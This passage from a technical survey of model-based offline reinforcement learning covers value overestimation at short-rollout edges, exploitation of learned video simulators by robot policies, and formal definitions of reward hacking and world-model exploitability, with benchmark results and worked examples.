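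This rules out exaggerated reward predictions as the cause of the explosion, but not every kind of model error. A model could predict an impossible next state, such as a robot halfway through a wall, and the critic could overrate that state while all the sampled rewards looked normal.

A test in a much simpler environment isolates the cause better. The state is a point on a plane, each action moves the point, and the reward depends on the point's position. Rollouts start inside a small square and last 10 steps, compared with 30 for a full episode. The algorithm again uses the true dynamics. Performance improved for about 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to move toward places it had no data on, and after about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states and its performance collapsed. The final policy moved toward an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the reward.

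Sims and colleagues then repeated the run with the correct values inserted only at edge-of-reach states, and the policy learned successfully. The correction affected just 0.4 per cent of the states over training, although the share was probably that small partly because correct values give the policy no incentive to visit edge-of-reach states. This is strong evidence about the toy world, but a comparable test on D4RL would need the true value of every edge-of-reach state, which is much harder to obtain.

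If short rollouts are the main problem, the success of penalties for model uncertainty needs another explanation. Sims and colleagues suggest that the penalties worked by accident. Uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be, so the penalty also discourages the policy from visiting those states. On three datasets, they found correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among critics, which they use to detect edge-of-reach states. The correlations are positive, but even the largest means that the two quantities share only about a quarter of their variance. They may also be correlated simply because both grow with distance from the data. The penalties could therefore have helped with both model errors and edge-of-reach states.

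### Pessimism about values instead of predictions

*Reach-Aware Value Learning* (RAVL) drops the penalty on the model and trains an ensemble of *N* critics, each of which uses the lowest estimate in the ensemble for its target:

$$Q^n(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;r+\gamma\min_{i=1,\dots,N}Q^i\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

In most of the tests, *N* is 10. At door 4, all ten critics have trained on nearly the same targets, so their estimates are similar and taking the lowest changes the value little. At door 5, they have no training targets, and their estimates may differ widely. If their errors are independent with a standard deviation of σ, the lowest estimate is on average 1.54σ below the true value, which makes the policy less likely to go there. Similar networks often make correlated errors, so RAVL adds a term to the training loss that pushes the critics apart. In the toy world, the critics' estimates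 differed much more for edge-of-reach states than for others.

The failed runs used two critics, so the usual safeguard of taking the lower of two values was not enough. With the larger ensemble and the true dynamics, RAVL averages 96.0 over the nine datasets in the table, compared with 38.5 for the penalised methods. With a learned model it averages 93.8, so it performs almost as well as with a perfect model.

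RAVL takes its ensemble from EDAC, which uses the same minimum without a world model. EDAC applies the minimum to the log, where it penalises any action that differs much from the behaviour policy's. RAVL applies it to rollouts, which already contain the current policy's actions, so it mainly penalises unfamiliar states and leaves the policy freer to depart from the log. This may explain why RAVL beats EDAC by about 13 points on HalfCheetah's medium and medium-replay data. However, RAVL trails EDAC by 11 points on Hopper's medium data, and its lead over all twelve D4RL locomotion datasets is only about one point.

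A more obvious response to a perfect model is to lengthen the rollouts. Rollouts are kept short to limit the accumulation of prediction errors, and a perfect model makes none. The collapse under true dynamics is therefore more a risk of keeping rollouts short when they no longer need to be than a risk of good models. The best length is harder to determine for an imperfect model.

### Giving up pessimism

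RAVL keeps pessimism but moves it from the model's predictions to the critics. Ni and colleagues wanted to remove pessimism, and they use a gambling machine with two arms to show why. Each pull pays 1 or nothing. The log contains 1,000 pulls of the first arm, which pays half the time, and none of the second. The members of an ensemble trained on this log agree about the first arm but disagree about the second, whose estimated uncertainty is about ten times as large. If the penalty for uncertainty is high enough, the agent always pulls the first arm, even if the second nearly always pays.

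Their alternative treats each model in the ensemble as a possible world and trains the policy to do well on average across them:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{m}\left[J(\pi,m)\right]$$

Here *m* is a model drawn at random from the ensemble. The policy has a memory of the episode so far, so it can learn to try the second arm, see how often it pays, and then settle on the better one. Ni and colleagues tested it for 100 pulls on each of a set of machines whose second arm paid between 1 and 99 per cent of the time. The agent did clearly better than a pessimistic one when the second arm was better, and slightly worse when the second arm was worse, because it had used some pulls to find that out.

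The agent can gain much more than it can lose by trying the second arm. If it needs ten pulls to judge the arm, and the arm pays 1 per cent of the time, it loses about 5 of an expected 50 successes. If the arm pays 99 per cent of the time, it gains 49.

But a bad pull of the machine wastes only that pull, whereas the delivery robot might fall down the stairs on its first attempt and never deliver another parcel. The approach also assumes that the agent is allowed to experiment after training, which a hospital would want to avoid. Ni and colleagues recommend restoring the penalty where safety matters most. The machine also has no states, so the example shows the benefit of giving up pessimism but doesn't test whether the values then explode.

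### The trade-off in rollout length

NEUBAY, the full method, relies on long rollouts to limit overestimation. Its critic trains with ordinary one-step updates along each rollout. Over *H* steps, these updates combine to give the first action much the same target as model-based value expansion, with *H* predicted rewards followed by a bootstrapped value. Any overestimate in that value is multiplied by γ*ᴴ*, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99 and the critic overrates the last state by 1,000, the target is too high by about 950 for a rollout of 5 steps, 370 for 100 steps and 7 for 500.

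Longer rollouts may also help because a state where one rollout stops is more likely to appear in the middle of another, where training does update its value.

The price is a longer list of predicted rewards, each of which may be wrong. Suppose that the next predicted reward is too high by *e*, and that the critic's value is too high by *B* wherever the rollout stops. Stopping after *H* steps leaves an error of γ*ᴴB* from the critic. Going one step further replaces it with γ*ᴴ*(*e* + γ*B*), which is smaller if

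$$e<(1-\gamma)\,B$$

With γ at 0.99, another rollout step is worthwhile as long as the error in its reward is below 1 per cent of the error in the critic's value. Almost any model is accurate enough if the values have exploded, but if the critic is only 10 too high, the reward must be accurate to within 0.1. Prediction errors usually grow along a rollout, so further steps may eventually do more harm than good, and this will happen sooner if the critic is accurate.

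Ni and colleagues prove a bound that follows the same logic, extending one by Sims and colleagues. If δ*ⱼ* limits the fitting error of the *j*th update, counting back from the end of the rollout, and ε is the error at its last state, the critic's error after *H* updates is at most

$$\delta_H+\gamma\,\delta_{H-1}+\dots+\gamma^{H-1}\delta_1+\gamma^H\varepsilon$$

This compares the critic with the policy's value inside the learned model and has no term for the model's own errors. If the model wrongly predicts a safe descent of the stairs, longer rollouts only give a more exact estimate of what the descent would be worth if the model were right.

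### Keeping long rollouts usable

NEUBAY therefore needs to stop rollouts before they enter regions where the model is unreliable. It measures how much the ensemble members' average predictions disagree for each recorded pair of state and action, and sets a threshold at a chosen quantile of these disagreements. A rollout ends when its disagreement exceeds the threshold, when the task's rule ends the episode, or when it reaches the maximum episode length. The default quantile is 1, so the threshold is the largest disagreement in the dataset.

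MOReL also cuts rollouts off at a disagreement threshold, but then gives the agent a large negative reward. NEUBAY instead uses the critic's ordinary value for the last state, so the cut-off limits reliance on the model without penalizing the policy for reaching that state. Two earlier offline methods with similar cut-offs also capped their rollouts, at 5 and 16 steps, whereas NEUBAY's only cap is the episode length.

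In 21 of the 23 tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. With γ at 0.99, the bootstrapped value still has a weight of 0.53 after 64 steps. Discounting therefore can't be the whole reason the values stayed under control in the tasks at the lower end of this range.

The ensemble has 100 models, compared with 5 in the original MBPO. Each model is supposed to represent one possible world, so each rollout uses the same model throughout. Drawing a new model at every step would mix several worlds in one rollout.

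The networks also use *layer normalisation*, which rescales their internal features to a fixed overall size. The model multiplies *n* of these features by a weight matrix *W* to predict the change from one state to the next. The normalised feature vector has length √*n*, so no predicted change can exceed √*n*‖*W*‖, where ‖*W*‖ measures the size of the weights. Over *H* steps, the predicted state can move by at most *H* times that amount. Without such a limit, a deviation that grows by half at every step becomes about 58 times as large after ten steps.

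In a test on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, predicted states diverged after about ten steps without layer normalisation but stayed bounded with it. A bounded prediction can still be wrong, so the cut-off remains necessary. In the same test, the ensemble's disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the accumulated prediction error. This is better evidence for ensemble uncertainty than the COMBO paper's regressions were against it, but the model was tested on its own training dataset, while COMBO's tests were harder because they required new behaviour.

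### What happens when the rollouts get shorter

Ni and colleagues tested how much rollout length matters by lowering the quantile, which makes the threshold stricter and ends rollouts sooner. Ten per cent of recorded pairs exceed the 0.9 quantile. If each rollout step independently had the same chance of exceeding it, a rollout would last 10 steps on average. At the 0.99 quantile, it would last 100. The table gives average scores, excluding three Adroit and two AntMaze datasets.

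| Cut-off quantile | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion | Adroit | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.999 | 69.6 | 58.8 | 17.8 | 35.8 |
| 0.99 | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 38.4 |
| 0.9 | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |

At the 0.9 quantile, the score was 5 or lower on 16 datasets. In these cases, the estimated Q-values were far above what the policies achieved, so the failure looks like the one Sims and colleagues found. The mazes are an exception, since their average falls unsteadily and by only a quarter.

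The comparison somewhat favours long rollouts, because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings for the highest quantile and kept them for the lower ones. Retuning might have recovered some of the loss, but probably not all of a drop from 80 to 22.

Shrinking the ensemble does less damage. With 20 models instead of 100, the D4RL locomotion average falls to 71.6, and with 5 it falls to 65.9. Removing the policy's memory lowers the D4RL average only to 75.8, and on NeoRL the version without memory does slightly better. So most of the method's success in the locomotion tasks doesn't come from the ability to experiment and adapt that the gambling example illustrates. In the mazes, however, removing memory lowers the average from 43.2 to 1.3.

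NEUBAY still has some safeguards. Ni and colleagues use "conservatism" to mean deliberate pessimism about offline data, so the term doesn't cover reinforcement learning's general safeguards against overestimation. They tune the share of real data in training for each dataset, and describe a large share as a softer way to limit trust in the model. They also tune the learning rate of the network that summarises the history, and suggest that a low rate curbs overestimation by slowing learning. The experiments therefore show that a method can do without explicit penalties if its rollouts are long, but they don't show that long rollouts alone are enough.

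### Putting the penalty back

To compare the two approaches more directly, Ni and colleagues added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY and left the rest unchanged. They divided the uncertainty by its average over the dataset, so that a weight of 1 lowers the reward by 1 point at average uncertainty. On D4RL locomotion, weights of 0.04 and 0.2 made almost no difference, with average scores of 79.8 and 80.4. A weight of 1 lowered the average score to 73.1, and a weight of 5 lowered it to 57.4. Strong penalties reduced scores mainly on poor data, as expected from the gambling example, and hardly affected the medium-expert datasets.

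Some datasets benefited a great deal:

- on Hopper's medium data, the score rose from 54.2 to 105.8;
- on Hopper's random data, it rose from 24.5 to 48.2, although the unpenalised runs had a standard deviation of 28.5, so luck may account for part of the gain;
- on human demonstrations of the pen task, it rose from 20.8 to 35.9.

Each of these gains required a different weight, which an offline user would have no sure way of finding.

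In the mazes, even a penalty weight of 0.04 reduced the average from 43.2 to 5.0, possibly because the penalty applies at every step while reaching the goal gives a single reward of 1. At average uncertainty, the penalties from 25 steps would cancel that reward.

Data quality seems to matter more than any general rule about pessimism. Ni and colleagues sorted their 33 datasets into three groups. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of the 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but only 3 of the 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. Narrow data give the model little to learn from beyond the recorded behaviour, and a penalty did not always make up for this.

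ADM-v2, another method from 2026, combines an uncertainty penalty with rollouts that last the whole episode. Ni and colleagues report that long rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong, and that very long ones could hurt when it was weak. This fits the trade-off above, because a penalty keeps the policy where the model is fairly accurate, which makes longer rollouts worthwhile.

### Random and high-dimensional worlds

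Both studies trace overestimation mainly to the end of short rollouts, where the critic supplies a value that training has not corrected. RAVL lowers this value, while NEUBAY reduces its weight. The studies give different impressions of how much model errors matter, but their rollout lengths can explain the difference. Models are usually accurate over the 1 to 5 steps that RAVL uses, whereas NEUBAY's rollouts continue for hundreds of steps and so need its cut-off and layer normalisation.

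The evidence comes mostly from simulated robots whose movements involve no chance. In a random world, almost every state has some chance of being reached early, so Sims and colleagues extend their definition of edge-of-reach states to those that every policy is very unlikely to reach before the last step. This makes being at the edge of reach a matter of degree, and they don't test how many updates a rare state needs before its value is safe from overestimation. Their result for MOPO might also change, because its penalty measures the spread of predicted outcomes, and even a perfect model of a random world predicts some spread. The penalty would then not vanish, but it would also apply to harmless randomness.

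Ni and colleagues assume a deterministic model and policy in their analysis of long rollouts. Their gambling machine is random, but it has no sequence of states in which prediction errors could accumulate. In a random environment, more rollouts would probably reach unfamiliar states by chance, and the cut-off would end them early. NEUBAY would then be left with short rollouts, on which it performs badly.

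Model errors may matter more when observations are high-dimensional. Sims and colleagues also tested RAVL on V-D4RL, a benchmark where the agent sees only images of the simulated robot. RAVL averaged 37.6, compared with 35.5 for the method it builds on, and did better on six of the eight datasets. But this version kept the penalty for model uncertainty, because removing it made the results worse. Sims and colleagues accept that the learned models for the standard D4RL tasks are unusually accurate, and that both problems may occur together elsewhere. NEUBAY was tested only on states of fewer than 50 numbers, not on images, so its results don't show whether rollouts of several hundred steps would remain usable when the model has to predict images.

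## Experiments on policies that exploit a learned simulator

Most of the robots discussed so far have states of a few dozen numbers, which a fairly small network can predict. Researchers now also train robots inside much larger world models that generate video. The policies in this work are *vision-language-action models*, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the banana on the plate", and output the movements of a robot arm. They usually learn by imitating demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can improve on imitation, but it takes thousands of trials that somebody has to supervise and reset. The world model is meant to replace the real robot in those trials.

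### A grasp that succeeds only on video

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a policy closes the gripper and the generated video shows a successful grasp. A *success detector*, a small classifier trained on labelled images, estimates the probability of success from the predicted frame and gives a reward of 1 if it is at least 0.5. When the real robot makes the same movements, the grasp fails. The paper calls this kind of systematic mismatch between generated and real outcomes *hallucination*.

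The error starts in the model, which predicted the wrong frames. The reward depends on those frames, so it is wrong too. Even a perfect detector would reward this grasp, because the frames it receives show it succeeding.

The detector can also make mistakes. If the video correctly shows the object slipping but the detector classifies the frame as a success, the coded reward differs from the intended one. In the simulator, this looks the same as an error in the video, since both give a reward of 1 for a movement that doesn't work. To tell them apart, one could repeat the movements on the real robot and run the detector on the real images. The video was wrong if the detector now reports a failure, but if it still reports a success, the detector is wrong and a better world model won't help.

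### Policy gradients without a value function

WoVR and the next two methods train the policy with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which has no critic. It generates a group of rollouts for the same task and compares each total reward *Rᵢ* with the others:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training then makes the actions in rollouts with a positive *A* more likely and those in rollouts with a negative *A* less likely. If two rollouts in a group of eight succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so each success gets an *A* of 1.62 and each failure gets −0.54. If one of the two successes is a hallucination, it also gets an *A* of 1.62.

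This procedure has no Q-values to overestimate. It does not bootstrap, and its rollouts cover the whole task, so it needs no critic to estimate the value of the last state. The policy can still exploit the model, because training favours any behaviour that earns a high return in the simulator.

### Controlling how the policy uses the simulator

WoVR is designed to keep hallucinations out of the training rollouts. Its video model, which has about 5 billion parameters, always receives the first frame of the episode and the four latest frames. The first frame keeps the scene from drifting as the model generates new frames from its own earlier output.

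Some rollouts also start from recorded frames shortly before the original policy tends to fail. The model then predicts only a short period before the decisive contact, so fewer errors accumulate. MBPO starts its rollouts from recorded states for a similar reason.

Finally, WoVR retrains the simulator once to counter the distribution shift that the improved policy causes. Jiang and colleagues record this policy acting in the real environment, retrain the simulator on the recordings and then continue training the policy.

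The WoVR experiments used LIBERO, a benchmark of manipulation tasks, with its simulator serving as the real environment. All methods had 2,500 real trajectories for each group of ten tasks. Starting from a policy trained on one demonstration per task, WoVR raised average success from 40.5 to 69.5 per cent. WMPO, an earlier method that uses its learned simulator as a direct replacement for the real one, reached 50.9 per cent. GRPO without a world model reached 44.6 per cent, presumably because 2,500 trials are too few for it. On the longest tasks, WMPO did not improve success, while WoVR raised it from 13.8 to 35.8 per cent.

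A further experiment on two of the four task groups separates the effects of the remedies:

| Version | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 50.0 |
| Simulator trained on 1,500 trajectories of the original policy | 75.8 |
| Simulator trained on 2,500 trajectories of the original policy | 77.5 |
| 1,500 original and 1,000 from the improved policy, all rollouts from the start of the task | 79.7 |
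| The same data, some rollouts from just before the critical point | 82.5 |

With the total held at 2,500 trajectories, collecting the last 1,000 with the improved policy adds 5 points, so the behaviour the data cover matters as well as the amount. However, most of the gain over imitation came without any retraining.

The training curves show the exploitation more directly. Before the update, success in the learned simulator could keep rising while success in the real environment lagged behind. The simulator therefore overestimated the policy's return, even though the method has no value function. After the update, the two curves moved closer.

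WoVR also improved performance on real robots. On a Franka arm, successes over three tasks rose from 46 to 72 out of 90 trials. On a less precise AgileX arm, they rose from 14 to 26.

### Scaling down suspicious rewards

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, leave the simulator as it is and reduce the reward for predictions that look unreliable. They train a separate network to give each clip of eight predicted frames a hallucination score between 0 and 1. To obtain training targets, they run recorded actions through the world model and compare the predicted frames with the recorded ones. The target is

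$$h^*=1-\tfrac14\sum_{m=1}^{4}q^{(m)}$$

where the four *q* measure image features, depth, motion and picture quality, each scaled from 0 to 1. After training, the network no longer needs the real frames. During reinforcement learning, the reward *R* for a clip with score *H* becomes

$$\hat R=(1-\alpha H)\,R$$

In the same group of eight, suppose the real success has a score of 0.1 and the hallucinated one 0.8. With α at 0.3, their rewards are 0.97 and 0.76, and their *A* values are about 1.86 and 1.34, so the policy still learns to repeat the hallucinated grasp, though less strongly than the real one. With α at 1, the *A* values are 2.41 and 0.20, and the hallucinated grasp has almost no influence.

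The penalty affects training only when successes in the same group have different scores. If every success has the same score, all the rewards shrink by the same factor, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels that factor. A group whose only successes are equally hallucinated would therefore train the policy as if there were no penalty. The method may also miss hallucinations that occur early in a rollout. If an object jumps into the gripper in one clip and the arm then carries it consistently to the plate, the later clip that earns the reward may have a low score.

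The score did well in a small test in which people judged 50 clips and labelled 18 of them as hallucinated. Given one hallucinated and one accurate clip, the score ranked them correctly 94 per cent of the time (confidence interval 86 to 99). Ranking by picture quality alone was correct 31 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, so a sharp picture does not indicate an accurate video. But the score could be less reliable on a trained policy than on a fixed set of clips, because reinforcement learning favours movements that earn high rewards, including those whose errors the score misses.

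On three LIBERO task groups, HaWMPO averaged 63.7 per cent, compared with 60.9 for a rerun of WoVR without its retraining step and 48.7 for imitation. The rerun matches HaWMPO without the penalty, so the penalty is worth 2.8 points on average. Nearly all of that comes from one group, where success rose from 69.2 to 77.2 per cent. On another group the penalty lowered it from 64.0 to 61.6 per cent, and only a stronger penalty, with α at 1 instead of 0.3, raised it to 66.2. (Chen and colleagues contradict themselves on whether they tuned α for each group, but the figures in their main comparison match a fixed value of 0.3.)

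The experiments also included two tasks on a G1 robot, putting a tissue in a box and putting headphones on a stand. Imitation succeeded in 27 of 40 trials, WoVR in 29 and HaWMPO in 32. Chance could easily account for differences of this size.

### Retraining the simulator on the policy's mistakes

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *World-VLA-Loop* that existing video models often show a successful grasp even when the gripper is slightly out of place. One likely reason is that public robot datasets were recorded for imitation learning and consist mostly of successes, so a model trained on them has hardly any examples of a grasp that narrowly misses.

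Liu and colleagues therefore collected narrow failures as well as successes, about 50 of each per task. They also built the success detector into the video model, as an extra output that predicts the reward from the model's internal representation of the frames. Both outputs train together:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{video}}+\lambda\sum_t(\hat r_t-r_t)^2$$

The second term penalises errors in the predicted reward *r̂*. It also pushes the shared representation to separate successes from near misses, which should improve the video.

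One test gave the model recorded actions and checked whether the predicted success or failure matched the real outcome. On two LIBERO tasks, the video was right in 92 and 90 per cent of cases. These figures fell to 60 and 66 per cent without near misses in the training data, and to 68 and 70 per cent without the reward output. A general vision-language model judged the same videos correctly in 84 and 58 per cent of cases, compared with 88 and 90 per cent for the built-in detector. The choice of detector can therefore add considerable reward error to any error in the video.

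Even the full system gets about one outcome in eight wrong across all the tasks tested, and a policy trained in it can learn to exploit those errors. This happened in a task where a real robot arm had to push a cube into a dustpan. After the first round of training, the policy moved the gripper in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly, because the simulator did not model that movement accurately. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, but by the definitions used here it is model exploitation.

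Their remedy is to run the new policy on the robot, add its successes and failures to the data, and retrain the simulator. They then train a policy in the updated simulator, starting again from the imitation policy. The results on two real tasks, with 30 trials each, were:

| Policy | Cup onto plate | Cube into dustpan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| After the first round | 36.7% | 40.0% |
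| After the second round | 50.0% | 53.3% |

The paper's headline gains of 36.7% and 26.6% are in percentage points. The success rate nearly quadrupled on the first task and doubled on the second. The second round added only four successes per task, and the paper included no comparison with a simulator retrained on the same amount of older data. WoVR's experiment included that comparison, and data from the improved policy also worked better there.

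The approach is limited to fairly short tasks. Picture quality deteriorates badly after about 300 frames, so Liu and colleagues left out LIBERO's longest tasks.

### Asking people which prediction looks real

Corrections can come from human judgement as well as from more robot trials. A person who watches a video of the delivery robot gliding down a staircase knows that it is wrong, even if no robot in the log ever took the stairs. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes to train world models on such judgements, with people choosing the more realistic of two predicted sequences.

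People have to be asked which rollout is more realistic. If they chose the one that did the task better, they might prefer a robot that reaches its goal by passing through a wall, and training would then reinforce the error.

The method scores a sequence σ by its log-probability under the world model, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a person prefers the first:

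$$\ell(\sigma)=\sum_t\log\hat T(s_{t+1}\,|\,s_t,a_t),\qquad P(\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,\ell(\sigma^1)-\ell(\sigma^0)}}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's choice. This is the standard way to learn a reward from human preferences, except that the world model's log-probability replaces the reward model.

Suppose the world model gives a smooth descent of the stairs a probability of 0.6 and a fall 0.2. For a single step, the formula reduces to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), so the predicted chance that a person finds the fall more realistic is 0.25 and the loss is 1.39. If training reverses the two probabilities, the chance rises to 0.75 and the loss falls to 0.29. The loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so 0.03 for the fall and 0.01 for the smooth descent would also give 0.29, even if the remaining 0.96 went to an absurd outcome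 that nobody had compared. If both options are wrong, the label only identifies the less wrong one.

Most comparisons would concern steps that the model already predicts well. RENEW therefore requests comparisons more often for states where an ensemble of three models disagrees, and recalculates the disagreement after each round of training. MOReL instead uses ensemble uncertainty to decide where the agent may not go. RENEW is unlikely to request comparisons about an error that all three models share, like the passable walls in Park and Lee's mazes.

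The experiments used a program instead of people to compare predictions. The program had access to the true next state and always chose the prediction closer to it. Each comparison covered a single step. The environments were small: mazes, sliding-tile puzzles, the box-pushing game Sokoban, the number game 2048 and two classic control problems.

Training a model from scratch took up to a million labels to match or beat training on 1,000 recorded transitions. Repairing an existing model took far fewer labels. With 1,600, RENEW raised the share of correctly predicted transitions in 10-by-10 mazes from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent, compared with 93.2 per cent when the questions were spread evenly. In 20-by-20 mazes, RENEW reached 94.9 per cent and evenly spread questions reached 93.2. At ten seconds per comparison, a person would take about four and a half hours to provide 1,600 labels and almost 2,800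 hours to provide a million.

With 100,000 labels on the small sliding-tile puzzle, RENEW had an error of 0.21, half the 0.42 from even questioning. On Sokoban, RENEW improved the original model, while even questioning made it worse. These results compare errors at a fixed number of labels and don't measure how many labels RENEW saves. But on both control problems, where states are continuous, even questioning did better at the setting that gave the lowest errors. Two predictions drawn from the same bell curve tend to be nearly alike, so comparing them provides little information, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that disagreement is a noisier guide to error on these problems.

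The experiments measured only the model's accuracy and did not train a policy in it. The repaired mazes should give a policy fewer errors to exploit, but the paper considers some exploitation essentially unavoidable in an imperfect model, and a policy needs only one useful error. The method also depends on mistakes that people can easily see, such as an object passing through a table. People would not easily notice a predicted blood pressure that is ten points too low.

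### Predicting where a model will hallucinate

Hansen and Wang (2026) argue in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage. They trained a video world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and found three kinds of failure. The model may misrepresent the current scene before predicting anything, for example by replacing an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a familiar one. It may ignore the action. It may also drift into an impossible event during a long rollout, such as a ball in Pong returning to play after a point.

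They also propose three warning signals that need no labels or extra training:

- how much a predicted frame changes when the model decodes it into an image and encodes it again;
- how much the prediction moves between the last steps of the process that generates it;
- how much predictions differ when generation starts from different random noise.

Scenes with a lot of movement raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each one by the typical amount of movement. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each normalised signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with the quality of the rollout. Part of this correlation may be an artefact, because they measured quality as the improvement over repeating the last frame, which is a poor prediction when much is moving. More movement therefore tends to raise the quality measure and lower the normalised signal, even if the model is no better. The signals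 identified failures better than the amount of movement alone did, so the artefact is unlikely to explain the whole correlation.

The signals can also direct data collection. The agent compares action sequences in the model and carries out the one with the highest predicted hallucination, which yields data where the model is weak. Hansen and Wang collected 50 trajectories this way for each of ten new tasks, retrained the model and used it for planning. Performance rose from 0.276 to 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.362 for the same amount of expert data. These results show that hallucination can be reduced, but calling it "preventable" overstates them.

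Data from random actions made the predicted videos much more accurate but lowered planning performance to 0.228, probably because random actions seldom reach the states that matter for the task. Average video quality is therefore a poor substitute for testing what a policy or planner does with the model.

### Value functions and fresh data

These experiments concern overestimated returns more than overestimated Q-values. By contrast, *WCM* (Fei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a value function, or critic, to predict both the return and a compressed form of the next state. The critic trains on episodes from the actual environment rather than a learned simulator. Its value loss compares each estimate with the return that followed, so the target contains no other value estimate. On simulated manipulation tasks, replacing an ordinary critic with this one raised one policy's success rate from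 78.8 to 84.4 per cent, and from 39.3 to 51.5 per cent on unfamiliar versions of the tasks. Predicting the next state can evidently help a critic, but success rates don't measure whether its values were too high.

| Work | What it trains | Value function | New information after the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoVR | Policy in a learned simulator | No | 1,000 trajectories of the improved policy per task group |
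| HaWMPO | Policy in a learned simulator | No | None |
| World-VLA-Loop | Policy in a learned simulator | No | Robot trials after each round |
| RENEW | World model only | No | Preference labels, no trials |
| Hansen and Wang | World model for planning | No | 50 trajectories per new task |
| WCM | Policy in the actual environment | Yes | Trials throughout training |

WoVR and World-VLA-Loop are no longer strictly offline once they send the improved policy back to the robot, because the new trials can correct errors that a fixed dataset would leave in place. HaWMPO trains its policy without further trials, but the choice of α still matters, and Chen and colleagues compared settings of α by how well the trained policies succeeded on LIBERO.

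## Theorems and arguments on faulty models and faulty rewards

The policies in the previous section exploited errors in particular simulators, and retraining on new trials removed some of those errors. Several theorems cover worlds with a finite number of states, and most of them give little reason to hope that enough work of this kind would leave a model with nothing to exploit or a reward with no loopholes.

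### Defining the two faults by rankings

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of what this report calls specification gaming. They compare two reward functions, such as the coded and the intended one, by how they rank policies. The pair is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

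$$J_{\text{coded}}(\pi')>J_{\text{coded}}(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{intended}}(\pi')<J_{\text{intended}}(\pi)$$

where *J* is the expected return. Switching from π to π′ then raises the coded return and lowers the intended one. If the set contains no such *inversion*, the pair is unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the coded return can never lower the intended one.

Their example is a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The intended reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If the coded reward gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, the pair of rewards is unhackable, because no choice of rooms earns more coded reward than another while earning less intended reward. If the coded reward gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms, the pair is hackable. Cleaning only the attic then earns more coded reward than cleaning the other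 two rooms, although it earns an intended reward of 1 instead of 2.

Whether a coded reward is hackable depends on which policies the robot can choose. The example allows only the eight combinations of rooms. Suppose the robot can also toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and the coded reward again counts only the attic and the bedroom. Tossing the coin and cleaning nothing else earns 0.5 on average under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen earns a coded reward of 0 and an intended reward of 1. The coded reward therefore ranks these two policies in the wrong order, which makes it hackable, although it was not hackable with the original eight policies.

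*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) doesn't define reward hacking by rankings, but says it occurs when the coded reward for some action in some state is far above the intended one. By this definition, a reward that is 5 points too high at every step is hacked for every action in every state, even though it ranks all policies correctly in a task that never ends. Rankings seem the better basis, since training compares policies with each other.

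*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies the same idea to world models. It keeps the reward fixed and compares the real environment with a learned model of it. The two are *exploitable* on a set of policies if the set contains π and π′ with

$$\hat J(\pi')>\hat J(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi')<J(\pi)$$

where *Ĵ* is the return in the model and *J* the return in reality.

In the earlier stairs example, the model predicts a safe descent and values the stairs at 9, while the lift is worth 5. If the robot really falls three times in ten, the stairs are worth 6.3, so the model overestimates them, but they are still the better choice. If the robot falls six times in ten, the stairs are worth only 3.6 and the model wrongly ranks them above the lift, and only this second error counts as exploitable in this comparison.

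### Why an inversion almost always exists

The main theorem of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* covers both faulty models and faulty rewards. It applies to two ways of assigning a return to each policy, which may come from two rewards or from two models. If neither gives every policy the same return, and the two don't rank the policies identically, then a set of policies that contains an *open subset* also contains an inversion. Roughly, an open subset consists of a policy that gives every action some probability, and all the policies that result from small changes to those probabilities.

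On some sets of policies, two rankings can differ without contradicting each other, because one contains a tie where the other does not, as with the eight combinations of rooms. The theorem shows that this harmless kind of difference cannot occur once the agent can vary its probabilities freely. Skalse and colleagues had already proved this for rewards in 2022.

A third option on the landing shows why. Suppose the robot can also park there for good, which is worth 0, and that it really falls three times in ten:

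| Choice | Return in the model | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 9 | 6.3 |
| Lift | 5 | 5 |
| Parking | 0 | 0 |

The model ranks all three choices correctly. Suppose the robot picks each choice with some probability, and a new policy raises the probability of the stairs by 1 percentage point, lowers that of the lift by 1.5 points and raises that of parking by 0.5 points. The return changes by 0.09 − 0.075 = +0.015 in the model but by 0.063 − 0.075 = −0.012 in reality, so the new policy looks better than the old one but is worse.

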